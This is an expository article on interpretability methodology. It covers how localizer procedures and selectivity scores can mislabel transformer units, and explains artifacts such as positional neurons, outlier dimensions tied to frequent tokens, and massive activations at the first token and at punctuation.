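# Artifacts that look like functional selectivity in transformer neurons

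## What it takes to call a transformer unit selective

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. While a transformer processes a prompt, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, which anyone with access to the model can record. A unit is any one of these numbers. Researchers call a unit selective when its value is reliably higher for one kind of input than for another, and they often name it after that input, such as an arithmetic neuron, a toxicity neuron or a Barack Obama neuron. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) lists published reports of single units, or small sets of them, for emotional content, grammatical number, gender bias, particular programming languages and individual facts.

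A unit may be named for an operation, meaning a process the prompt calls for, such as adding or comparing, or for an entity, meaning a thing the prompt names, such as a person or a city. The name can be wrong even when the measurement behind it is right. If something other than the named operation or entity makes the unit's values differ, the apparent selectivity is an artifact.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the units that perform addition in a model. She runs the model on 100 prompts such as "36 + 47 =" and 100 prompts such as "The capital of Peru is", then looks for units with higher values on the sums. She will certainly find some. Whether she can call them addition units depends on how the model works, how she turns recordings into scores, and how else the two sets of prompts differ.

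### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. To study how models do arithmetic, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*) used prompts of exactly four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and the equals sign. "The capital of Peru is" has five tokens if "Peru" is a single token. These counts leave out the special start-of-text token that many models put in front of the prompt.

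Each token then receives a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, or blocks, and every block adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and a single place in the list is a residual-stream dimension. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at block i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

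where a(i) is the output of attention and m(i) the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block). After the last block the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

Attention moves information between tokens. To complete "36 + 47 =" the model has to combine two numbers that stand at earlier positions, and Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP works on each token separately. In its basic form it computes

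h_j = σ(w_j · x + b_j)  and then  m = Σ_j h_j v_j

with x the incoming vector, w_j an input pattern that the model learned in training, b_j a constant, and σ a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. (The output usually has a further constant, omitted here.) The number h_j is an MLP neuron. The vector v_j is what that neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to h_j. Llama and many other recent models have a gated version, h_j = σ(g_j · x)(u_j · x), in which a neuron can take large values of either sign.

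An MLP neuron can therefore be interpreted both by the inputs that raise its activation h_j and by its output vector v_j. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B that activates strongly on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =". Its output vector raises the scores of number tokens in the same range.

### MLP neurons and residual-stream dimensions

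*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to one dimension of any activation inside the network. Some studies of selectivity record MLP neurons and others record residual-stream dimensions, but the two are not equally suited to functional labels.

The transformer architecture gives individual residual-stream dimensions no special standing. Suppose we apply the same rotation to every vector that a component writes into the stream, and the opposite rotation wherever a component reads from it. The model behaves exactly as before (setting aside details of how it rescales vectors between layers), but dimension 17 is now a blend of all the old dimensions. If it was an "addition dimension" before the rotation, it no longer is, even though the model still does addition the same way.

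The same trick fails inside the MLP because σ acts on each number separately. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and −2 before the nonlinearity. ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the values become roughly 3.5 and 0.7. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −2, so the result depends on the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis, and gives transformer MLPs as an example of having one and the residual stream as an example of lacking one.

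Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets taken from the MLP's output, which has the same axes as the residual stream. They hypothesize that this is because MLP neurons have a privileged basis.

The case against residual-stream dimensions is weaker than the rotation argument suggests, because training depends on the choice of axes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the step size of each weight separately. De Varda and colleagues tested 12 models by matching each unit in one model to its best-correlated unit in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the models' own axes did better in all 12 comparisons. The best rotation they found did far better than either.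 A single residual-stream dimension is therefore slightly more meaningful than an arbitrary direction.

A privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* states that features often fail to align with the axes even when there is an incentive for them to do so. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models that differed only in their random initialization and found that 1 to 5% of MLP neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Many of the rest respond to several unrelated things, so although MLP neurons are the better place to look for a nameable unit, any given neuron is unlikely to be one.

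### The localizer procedure

Most claims of selectivity come from some version of the localizer, a procedure that neuroscientists developed for brain scans. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al., 2024) adapted it to language models to look for units selective for language. Applied to the addition study, the procedure works as follows.

1. Write two sets of prompts: a target set A (the sums) and a control set B (the capitals).
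2. Run the model on every prompt and record every unit at every token. AlKhamissi and colleagues record the residual stream after each block, which for LLaMA-3-8B means 32 blocks of 4,096 dimensions, or 131,072 units.
3. Pool: reduce each unit's values over the tokens of a prompt to one value.
4. Score each unit by how much its pooled values on A exceed those on B.
5. Rank all units by score.
6. Select the top of the ranking, often the top 1%, which here is 1,310 units.

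How a study pools a unit's activations across tokens determines which units can rank as selective. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the value at the last token to find language units, but the mean over all tokens to find units involved in reasoning and in social inference. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a study of toxic text, used the maximum. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched for MLP neurons specific to one person or place, using the value at the last token of the name.

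The entries for three invented units compare each unit's pooled value on "36 + 47 =" with its pooled value on "The capital of Peru is".

| Unit | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on "=", 0 on other tokens | 6 against 0 | 1.5 against 0 | 6 against 0 |
| 6 on "+", 0 on other tokens | 0 against 0 | 1.5 against 0 | 6 against 0 |
| 10 on the first token, 0 on other tokens | 0 against 0 | 2.5 against 2.0 | 10 against 10 |

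The unit in the last row does exactly the same thing on every prompt. Under mean pooling it still separates the two sets without error, because 10 divided by four tokens is more than 10 divided by five. Values of this kind are common enough that de Varda and colleagues leave the first token out of their averages. In most of their models, that token had an activation norm (the overall length of its vector) orders of magnitude larger than other tokens had, which inflated their results.

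A rule that keeps the top 1% of 131,072 units returns 1,310 whether or not any unit responds to the contrast. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) instead keeps units that pass a significance test at the 5% level, corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 6,550 units would pass by chance even if the two sets made no difference to any of them. Repeating the search on fresh prompts also helps rule out units selected by chance. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran a localizer separately on two halves of their sentences for each of 67 points of English grammar, and between 63% and 95% of the selected units recurred. Chance does not produce that much overlap, but a difference in length or punctuation would, because it is present in both halves.

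### Four selectivity scores

Write a and b for a unit's mean pooled value on set A and set B, s_A and s_B for the standard deviations, and n_A and n_B for the numbers of prompts. The common scores are

- the mean difference, a − b;
- the Welch t-statistic, t = (a − b) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B), which divides the difference by its standard error;
- the selectivity index, (a − b) / (a + b);
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals P(x_A > x_B) + ½ P(x_A = x_B) for a random prompt from each set.

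AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sum gives a higher value than a randomly chosen capital prompt, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

Rescaling a unit's values affects these scores differently. An example unit has normally distributed values with a mean of 2 on the sums and 1 on the capitals, a standard deviation of 1 on both, and 100 prompts in each set.

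| Score | Original values | All values × 10 | All values + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Welch t | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| (a − b)/(a + b) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Only the mean difference changes when every value is multiplied by ten. Units differ widely in the size of their values, so ranking by mean difference favours units whose values are generally large. Standardising first is one way to put them on a common scale. Yona and colleagues subtract each neuron's mean over 399 generic prompts and divide by its standard deviation over the same prompts.

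Multiplying both values by the same constant leaves the index unchanged, but adding a constant to both can shrink it toward zero. The index also requires non-negative values. With a = 1.0, it equals 19 when b = −0.9 and −21 when b = −1.1, so a small change in b reverses the ranking. The index is therefore reasonable for ReLU neurons but poor for residual-stream dimensions or gated neurons, which can take negative values.

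Neither change affects the t-statistic, but it measures how certain a difference is, not how large it is. With 10,000 prompts in each set, the unit in the table would have a t of 71, while its AUROC would stay at 0.76 and about one pair of prompts in four would still be in the wrong order. When a unit hardly varies within each set, t can be very large even for a tiny difference. The invented first-token unit is always 2.5 in one set and 2.0 in the other, so it has no spread within either set and its t has no upper limit.

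Sign also complicates selectivity, because a strongly negative value can be as much of a response as a strongly positive one. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which applies AUROC to neurons in models of protein sequences, uses 1 − AUROC for neurons whose values on the concept are mostly negative. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take absolute values before computing t. A unit at +3 on every sum and −3 on every capital prompt separates the two sets perfectly, but taking absolute values removes the difference.

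All four scores have the same input, two lists of pooled values. Anything that pulls the lists apart will raise them.

### What separates a sum from a capital

The researcher chose her prompts to differ in one respect, adding against naming a country. They differ in many more.

| Property | "36 + 47 =" | "The capital of Peru is" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Numbers and symbols | English words |
| Tokens shared by the whole set | "+" and "=" | "The", "capital", "of", "is" |
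| First token | A number | "The" |
| Length | 4 tokens | 5, or more for a longer name |
| Punctuation and case | Mathematical symbols, no letters | No symbols, two capital letters |
| Last token | "=" at position 4 | "is" at position 5 or later |
| Expected next token | A number, 83 | A name, Lima |
| Kind of text | Worksheet, table, code | Encyclopaedia, quiz |

The expected next token matters because the model's vector at the last position increasingly encodes a prediction of it. Numbers and city names occur at different rates in the training text, and "83" and "Lima" were not matched for frequency. A late-layer unit could therefore score well by tracking how common the predicted token is.

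Last-token pooling makes some of these problems worse. Every value in list A then comes from an equals sign and every value in list B from the word "is", so the localizer in effect compares two tokens. Writing more prompts from the same two templates does not help, since each new sum also ends in "=".

The control set is not neutral either, because its prompts require recalling a fact and name an entity. A unit can score high by activating unusually weakly on countries, even if it does nothing special on sums. Conversely, a very negative score could suggest a country unit, a fact-recall unit or a unit for the word "capital".

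Even with all of this matched, "addition" might be too narrow or too broad a label for the unit. Comparing addition with capitals can't show whether the unit responds to adding in particular, or also to subtracting or just reading numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the neurons most important for each of the four arithmetic operators were unique to that operator, while the rest were also important for at least one other. Many of these neurons responded only to sums with particular patterns, such as a number within a certain range or two identical numbers.

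### Correlation, specificity and use

"Unit 5,000 is an addition neuron" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. It can mean that the unit's value correlates with the condition, so it is higher on prompts like the sums than on prompts like the capitals. It can mean that the unit is specific, responding to addition itself and to none of the properties that accompany addition in the prompts. It can also mean that the model uses the unit to add.

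Repeating a localizer with a sensible score on new prompts establishes that a unit's activity correlates with addition. Showing that the unit is specific to addition requires prompts that separate addition from its correlates. For example, "The sum of 36 and 47 is" calls for addition without "+" or "=", and it ends in the same word as the capital prompts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer in each format separately, and the three lists overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The equals sign in one format cannot explain why a neuron appears on all three lists. The equivalent test for a unit that seems selective for an entity is to change the spelling or language of the entity's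 name. Yona and colleagues found that most variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same MLP neuron in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They report similar stability for acronyms such as "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages.

Recording a unit's activations cannot establish whether the model uses the information they carry, because that is a causal question. A unit may carry information that no later component uses, or that dozens of other units also carry. The standard approach is ablation, in which researchers replace the unit's value with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and see what the model can no longer do.

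How reliably a unit correlates with a condition doesn't show how much the model relies on it. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic and set the top 1% of units to zero. Accuracy on mathematical benchmarks fell no more than it did after zeroing control units. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, zeroing the lowest-ranked units reduced accuracy significantly more. In the grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, ablating the selected units reduced accuracy by 7.6% on average, against 1.7% for random units, so the selection did find units the models use. But the points of grammar whose units recurred most reliably were not the ones where ablation reduced accuracy most.

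Ablation also has to show that the unit matters more for one task than for others, because removing a unit that every task needs will ruin addition along with everything else. Yona and colleagues checked for this by comparing the effect on facts about different people. Multiplying the Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found an entity-specific effect for 131 of the 200 neurons they tested in that model. The causal evidence was weaker in models from other families.

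### An artifact is relative to the claim

An artifact is a high selectivity score that comes from something other than the operation or entity named in the unit's label. The error is in the label, and the unit itself may be an orderly part of the model.

Suppose an MLP neuron takes the value 2 at the first four positions of any text and 0 from the fifth position on. With last-token pooling, it scores 2 on every sum, because the sums end at position 4, and 0 on every capital prompt, because those end later. Its AUROC and its index are both 1, the highest possible for a neuron that is never negative, and both will stay at 1 on any number of fresh prompts from the same templates. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found positional neurons of this general type in Meta's OPT models. They are active within certain ranges of positions and silent outside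 them, whatever the text is about. The high score is sound evidence that the neuron responds to position. Calling it an "addition neuron" would be wrong, because its response disappears when a sentence is put in front of the sum, even though the model still has 36 and 47 to add.

A neuron that responds only to "=" is a genuine token detector, meaning that it activates if and only if the current token is one of a few specific tokens. It isn't selective for addition, because it will also respond to "x =" in a line of code that performs no addition. No label fits a unit that reached the top 1% by luck.

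A functional label can be partly accurate. The Llama neuron for answers between 150 and 180 responds to subtraction problems, so calling it a subtraction neuron is more accurate than calling the positional neuron an addition neuron. The label would still mislead anyone who expected the neuron to respond to "226 − 10 =", because the answer, 216, is outside that range.

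## Outlier dimensions, which are large on almost every input

Some units rank near the top in a localizer because their values are large on almost every input. An outlier dimension is a residual-stream dimension with unusually large values on most tokens, whatever the text. Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations, which are single extreme values that appear only at particular tokens.

In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues described outlier dimensions in BERT, an early transformer, and Timkey and van Schijndel argued that such "rogue dimensions" obscure the quality of a model's representations. The usual definition comes from work on quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. If one value is far larger than the rest, the coarse scale must cover it, and many small values round to zero.

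In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) count a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude is at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. They chose 6.0 because keeping every dimension with values that large in higher precision stopped quantization from harming the model. They set the percentages so that their smallest model (125 million parameters) would have exactly one outlier dimension. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in six dimensions. These values were up to 20 times larger than those in other dimensions, and almost every outlier dimension was either always positive or always negative.

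A fixed threshold of 6.0 does not transfer well between models. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the same criterion to its own models with 6 billion parameters and found no outlier dimensions. To tell whether a candidate unit is an outlier, a researcher should therefore compare it with the other dimensions of the same layer.

### Why a few dimensions become so large

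If the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary, outlier dimensions should not exist. A large feature would point in a random direction and spread over all d axes, with roughly 1/√d of its size on each, or 1/64 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates what makes the axes special.

Their measure was kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. For the values x in one token's vector, with mean μ, it is

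κ = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²

where E is the average over dimensions. Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of 3. Changing one of 4,096 such values to 20 raises it to about 35.

Elhage and colleagues first suspected layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each block reads it, because it usually has a separate learned scale for each dimension. They replaced it with a version that treats all dimensions alike, and the extreme values remained. They next considered rounding errors, but rotating the whole model barely changed its loss. That left the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's gradient. They attributed the extreme values to Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out alternatives but had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

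Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a small model of 12 million parameters. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, whose steps do not depend on the choice of axes. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, where kurtosis was 140 with Adam and between 3 and 5 with SGD. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before scaling them and rotates the resulting step back. It reduced kurtosis to 3.0 and barely changed the quality of the model's predictions. However, kurtosis rose to 381 when they kept OrthoAdam but gave the normalization layers a separate learned scale for each dimension.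 Adam had produced outliers without those scales, so in these models either Adam or the learned scales were enough to produce outliers.

The developers of some newer models, including GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, used the Muon optimizer, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) classifies Muon and plain gradient descent among four optimizers whose results do not depend on the axes, and Adam among five whose results do. Models trained with Muon may still have outlier dimensions, because Muon alone does not remove outliers sufficiently, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Combining Muon with a single normalization scale per layer and a change to the embeddings did remove them from a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

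The optimizer explains why the large values line up with single dimensions, but a model may still use them. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that the large values control the size of everything else in the vector. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides every value by the vector's root mean square. Suppose 4,095 dimensions have magnitude 1 and one has magnitude 200. The root mean square is about 3.3, so the ordinary values shrink to 0.3. The outlier shrinks to 61, and a learned scale can then make it negligible. In one of their models, that scale was as low as 0.004 for the outlier dimension, compared with about 1 for most others. A scale of 0.004 would reduce the 61 to 0.24.

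Capping the residual stream at 100 made training fail in their standard model. When they kept Adam but supplied the rescaling through a separate gate, the largest value fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. *S2D* (2026) instead calls the extreme magnitudes mainly artifacts of optimization. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the OrthoAdam models show that a transformer can do without outlier dimensions, and the capping experiments show that one trained in the usual way may come to depend on them.

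Neither account gives outlier dimensions a role specific to addition, and ablating them affects far more than arithmetic. In the models that Dettmers and colleagues studied, zeroing at most seven outlier dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. A large drop in arithmetic accuracy after ablating outlier dimensions is therefore weak evidence that they are specialized for arithmetic.

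### How size alone produces a high score

Suppose the researcher looking for addition units ranks residual-stream dimensions by the difference between their mean values on 100 sums and on 100 capital prompts. Three invented dimensions, each with normally distributed values on both sets of prompts, show how this ranking can go wrong.

| Dimension | Mean on sums | Mean on capitals | Standard deviation | Mean difference | Welch t | AUROC |
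|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 0.58 |
| Outlier | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 0.58 |
| Selective | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 17.7 | 0.96 |

The outlier dimension is the ordinary dimension multiplied by 20, so both are 3% higher on sums and have the same t-statistic and AUROC. Ranking by mean difference still puts the outlier first, ahead of another dimension that separates the two sets almost perfectly.

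An outlier can also rank high when it does not respond to the contrast. Suppose none of a layer's 4,096 dimensions distinguishes sums from capitals, and the researcher ranks them by absolute mean difference. With 100 prompts in each set, chance gives an ordinary dimension a difference of around 0.014 and the outlier one of around 0.28. Only 1% of the ordinary dimensions will have a difference above 0.036, but the outlier will exceed that about 90% of the time.

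Repeating the search on fresh prompts does little to rule out the outlier, because it again has a 90% chance of ranking in the top 1%. It would rank there in both searches about 81% of the time, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary dimension. The researcher could easily mistake this consistency for a reliable response.

A better check is to divide the sums at random into two groups and run the localizer on them. The two groups don't differ systematically, so any dimension that repeatedly ranks highest does so because of its scale.

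### Outlier dimensions and common next words

The second cause of false labels does not depend on scale. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token. They gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and recorded the prediction for the first token of the next word.

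They ranked the absolute values of all last-layer dimensions on all passages together, and called a dimension an outlier if its median absolute value was in the top 1%. Such a dimension is large relative to the others on at least half of the inputs. Most of the outliers they found were not outliers in earlier layers, so the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, which requires a dimension to be an outlier in at least a quarter of the layers, could miss them.

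Macocco and colleagues then set the outlier dimensions to zero and compared the accuracy of each model's predictions and the number of different tokens it predicted.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Different tokens, full model | Different tokens, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
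| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, zeroing the outliers made predictions less accurate and more varied, which is consistent with the outliers pushing the model toward a small set of words.

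Macocco and colleagues identified those words with the reverse experiment, keeping only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B and zeroing the other 5,084. The model then predicted "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times. It was right in 4.7% of cases, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept 36 random dimensions. Even a crude strategy of always guessing a common word is sometimes right, because "the" or "a" was the correct answer for 7.5% of the passages.

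They also compared how often Pythia-12B predicted each token with how common the token is in Wikipedia text. Removing the outliers lowered the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.53, so the model's preference for common words weakened but did not disappear. The link between outlier dimensions and common words held for five of the eight models. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B hardly changed when their outliers were removed, and StableLM-12B became less accurate but showed no clear preference for common words.

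### How the model predicts anything else

An outlier dimension is large on most inputs, including those where the next word is rare. The score of a candidate token t is

score(t) = Σᵢ cᵢ u(t,i)

where cᵢ is the value of dimension i in the last layer and u(t,i) is a fixed weight that connects the dimension to the token. Because the score is a sum, Macocco and colleagues could separate the part that comes from outlier dimensions from the part that comes from all the others.

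Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions act like a constant bonus for common words, which the other dimensions have to outweigh. To test whether the outliers instead raise common words only where they fit and lower them elsewhere, they looked at passages where Pythia-12B predicted "States". The outliers still added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as in passages where the model did predict "the". The model predicted "States" because the other dimensions together raised that word's score by more.

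Saved versions of Pythia-12B show when this arrangement developed. After 500 training steps, the model had one outlier dimension but already predicted words such as "the", "and" and "of" too often. The number of outliers reached 22 at step 3,000 and 38 at step 4,000, but removing them at step 4,000 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Removing them lowered it by 3.3 points at step 16,000 and by 8.7 at the end of training. The model therefore learned to guess common words before most of its outlier dimensions appeared, and only later came to rely on those dimensions to do so.

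### From common words to an "addition unit"

Outlier dimensions are large on almost every input, but their values still vary, so they can separate two sets of prompts. For each last-layer dimension, Macocco and colleagues correlated its value on each passage with the frequency of the token the model predicted next. Most ordinary dimensions had correlations near zero, while many outlier dimensions had much stronger ones. In those dimensions, the value depends partly on how common the predicted token is.

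Suppose the researcher replaces the capital prompts with everyday sentences such as "She put the keys on", where the likely next word is "the". After a sum, the correct next word is a number such as 83, which is much rarer. A hypothetical outlier dimension might average 21 before common words and 24 before rarer ones, with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 prompts in each set, its higher values on sums would give a t-statistic of 10.6 and an AUROC of 0.86. It would look like a good candidate for an addition unit, although its response doesn't depend on adding.

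Macocco and colleagues did not run a localizer, so this false label is an inference from their correlations. The capital prompts offer a simple test. "The capital of Peru is" should be followed by "Lima", which is also rarer than "the" but requires no arithmetic. If the dimension is just as high there, it probably reflects how common the next word is.

### Checks for outlier dimensions

Standardising each unit against a varied set of generic prompts removes the advantage of scale, so the outlier and the ordinary dimension in the earlier table would get the same score. It does not correct for word frequency, and the invented dimension that averages 21 and 24 is still one and a half standard deviations higher on sums. Standardising can also exaggerate trivial changes. If a unit's standard deviation on the generic prompts is only 0.001, a shift of 0.01 becomes a score of 10.

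Rank-based scores such as AUROC also don't depend on a unit's scale, and they don't need a separate set of generic prompts. But they discard the size of a difference. A unit whose value is always 20.01 on sums and 20.00 on capitals gets a perfect AUROC of 1, even if a change of 0.01 has no effect on later computation. A unit that responds to word frequency can also rank the prompts in the right order, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out that explanation.

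Plotting a unit's values on a large sample of ordinary text shows whether it is an outlier. An outlier dimension is far from zero on most tokens and usually keeps the same sign. High kurtosis is a quick sign that a layer contains such dimensions, but it does not identify them. An outlier may still carry specific information. Caples and Neuhaus mention early, unpublished evidence that interpretable features can line up with outlier dimensions, so dropping every outlier before the search could discard a real finding.

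To test for word frequency directly, the researcher can choose sums and control prompts for which the model's predicted next tokens are equally common. She needs the tokens the model actually predicts because the model may answer a sum incorrectly. The match is still approximate, because few developers release their training data. Macocco and colleagues therefore had to estimate frequencies from Wikipedia, where "83" may be more or less common than in the model's training data.

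For a last-layer dimension, a researcher can also use the weights u(t,i) to see which tokens it pushes up. If "the", "of" and "and" rank near the top or bottom, the dimension probably affects common words in general. Expected tokens matched for frequency can still differ in other ways. If the expected token is a number after every sum and a name after every control prompt, a unit that helps the model produce numbers of any kind, including dates and page numbers, will pass all of these checks.

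## Massive activations at the first token and at punctuation

Some residual-stream dimensions have ordinary values on almost every token but values in the hundreds or thousands on one or two. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude after the same layer. In one recording from Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the median was 0.2 and the five largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The first four are massive activations, or spikes for short, but the fifth is only about 800 times the median.

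Outlier dimensions, by contrast, are large on most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the outlier criterion of Dettmers and colleagues to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, none of which contained massive activations. The test texts were 4,096 tokens long, so a dimension with two spikes was extreme on only 0.05% of tokens, far below the criterion's 6% threshold. On an eight-token prompt, one spike makes up 12.5% of the tokens, so the dimension could meet the criterion. Long texts are therefore better for distinguishing massive activations from outlier dimensions.

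Spikes also need their own remedy. Scores that ignore scale, such as AUROC and the Welch t-statistic, do not help, because a spike's average over a prompt depends strongly on the prompt's length.

### Where the spikes fall

All massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are in dimensions 1415 and 2533. They occur at the first token and at the first period or newline, if the text has one. LLaMA2-13B has them in dimensions 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. Sun, Chen and colleagues sort models into three groups by where these activations occur.

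| Tokens with spikes | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| First token, punctuation, and words with little meaning such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In LLaMA2-70B, the number tokens "0" and "2" also have spikes in some contexts, such as dates and years. A search for number units in that model could therefore find a spike dimension.

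The location also depends on whether the prompt begins with the special start-of-text token, which Sun, Chen and colleagues left out of most experiments. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) tested a sentence beginning with "Summer" with and without this token. In LLaMA2-7B, adding the token moved the first spike from "Summer" to the new token, and the period kept its spike. In Mistral-7B, only the first period had a spike without the token, and adding the token removed it. This disagrees with the grouping above, which also lists the first token for Mistral-7B. Researchers should check where spikes occur in the exact model and prompt format they use.

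### How a spike forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the extreme values to one or two early "step-up" blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, the step-up block is the MLP of layer 2. Its neurons are gated, and on tokens that develop spikes the nonlinear function σ hardly changes its input. This leaves h_j ≈ (g_j · x)(u_j · x), where x is the normalized input vector. In the neurons responsible, g_j and u_j point in nearly the same direction, so each neuron roughly squares a number. The MLP then adds approximately

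m_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k d cos²θ

to spike dimension k. Here λ_k is a large constant, s is a direction of length 1, d is the number of dimensions, and θ is the angle between x and s. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.9 with s gets 324 times as much as a token with a cosine of 0.05.

The spike dimensions share nearly the same s, so they spike together in a nearly fixed ratio. The four massive activations in the LLaMA2-7B recording fit this pattern, since 2,622/1,547 is 1.69 and 802/477 is 1.68.

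A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, and that transformation turns its vector toward s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens in first position, and 99.65% of them developed spikes. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Periods and newlines are exceptions because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so attention transforms them in nearly the same way as a first token.

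Two more studies locate the cause in an early MLP. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes the first-token spike to one layer's MLP and reports that the normalization before it regulates the spike's size. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single dimension of the MLP's input controls whether a token develops a spike. This would fit the shared-direction account if s lay mostly along one axis.

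A spike persists after it is written because later blocks usually add 100 to 1,000 times less to the spike dimensions. Near the end of the model, a "step-down" block cancels the spike by adding values of the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, this is the MLP of layer 31 of 32. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that without residual connections, massive activations still form in early layers but mostly do not persist through the network.

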